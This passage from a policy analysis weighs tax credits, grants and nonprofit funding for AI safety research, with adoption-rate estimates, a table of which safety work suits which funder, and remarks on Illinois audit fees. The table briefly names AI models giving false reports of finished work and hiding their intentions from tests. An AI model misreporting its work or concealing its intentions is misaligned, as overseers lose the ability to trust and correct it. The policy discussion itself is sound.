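The result is also sensitive to the other assumptions. If the elasticity is 0.5, the credit produces only about $16 million of additional research and 2.1 methods in use, and the nonprofit needs an adoption rate of 24 percent. If the elasticity is 1 but half of the developers' extra methods benefit only customers, by fixing faults that bother them, the nonprofit needs a similar rate, 22 percent.

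The table also counts a method as "in use" even if only one developer adopts it. Suppose there are five developers, and each is equally likely to adopt any given nonprofit method. If developers that claim the credit keep their methods to themselves, the credit leads to four adoptions in total. The nonprofit's nine methods have 45 chances of adoption, so the nonprofit matches the credit at an adoption rate of 9 percent. If the credit requires publication, and the other four developers adopt the published methods as readily as they adopt a nonprofit's, the nonprofit overtakes the credit above 16 percent.

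A government that wants to choose well should therefore find out how often developers use outsiders' methods. It could ask developers which published methods they used in their latest models and why they rejected others, which would cost far less than $30 million.

### Which work suits which funding

| Kind of safety work | Best source of money | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults that customers notice, such as false reports of finished work | The developer, without a subsidy | It loses sales or a release if it fails |
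| Research on unreleased models that brings in little revenue | A grant or contract to the developer, or a narrow credit | Outsiders lack the models and computing power |
| Theory, and new methods that researchers can test on public models | Nonprofits and universities | Developers have no special advantage, and everyone can use the results |
| Tests of whether models hide their intentions | Nonprofits, with developers' agreement to use them | Developers may not want a test their own model could fail |
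| Audits and investigations of incidents | A fee on developers, with a public body choosing the auditor | Developers shouldn't choose who judges them |
| Safeguards that protect outsiders but delay a release | Nonprofit research, followed by a rule | Each developer would lose time by acting alone |

Illinois already comes close to this arrangement for audits. The state can charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of running its law, but each company hires its own auditor. The engrossed bill forbade the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other and barred payments that depended on the audit's result. But an auditor may still hope to be hired again next year, so the state would do better to collect the audit fees and assign the auditors itself.

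The narrow credit is the hardest option in the table to justify. It improves on a grant only if developers know much better than officials which experiments are worth running. Officials would still have to check each project for commercial value, which is most of the work of awarding a grant.
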